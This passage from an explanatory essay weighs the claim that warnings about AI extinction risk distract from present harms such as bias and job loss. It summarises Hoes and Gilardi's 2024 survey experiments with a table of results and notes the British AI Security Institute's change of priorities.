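The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them.

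They find little support for the first premise. Executives had plenty of influence over policy before anyone discussed extinction. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, though he signed a milder law on catastrophic risks a year later. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also doubt the second premise, because attention is not a fixed quantity. More investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm, and alarm about one danger can make people take others more seriously. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this last point more bluntly, and suggests assuming that claims of distraction are false unless there is evidence for them.

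But Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. A team with a fixed staff has to choose which problems to work on. If it believes bias is the main problem, it will spend its time cleaning up training data, which someone worried about loss of control may think useless.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, each with a line or two of text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only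 in topic. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

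| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant, and the fall of 0.42 just missed the usual threshold. That fall is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the larger third study, which was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them.

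This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals care less about bias or lost jobs, at least for the few minutes after they read five headlines. The experiments did not test the effect of years of such headlines. They also measured what people worry about, whereas the original complaint was largely about budgets and laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people picture AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

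Institutions do sometimes choose to work on some AI harms over others. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's new priorities included fraud and child abuse as well as the use of AI to help make chemical and biological weapons. This looks only partly like the trade-off the critics fear, because some of the work that displaced the work on bias also addressed harm that people already do with AI.
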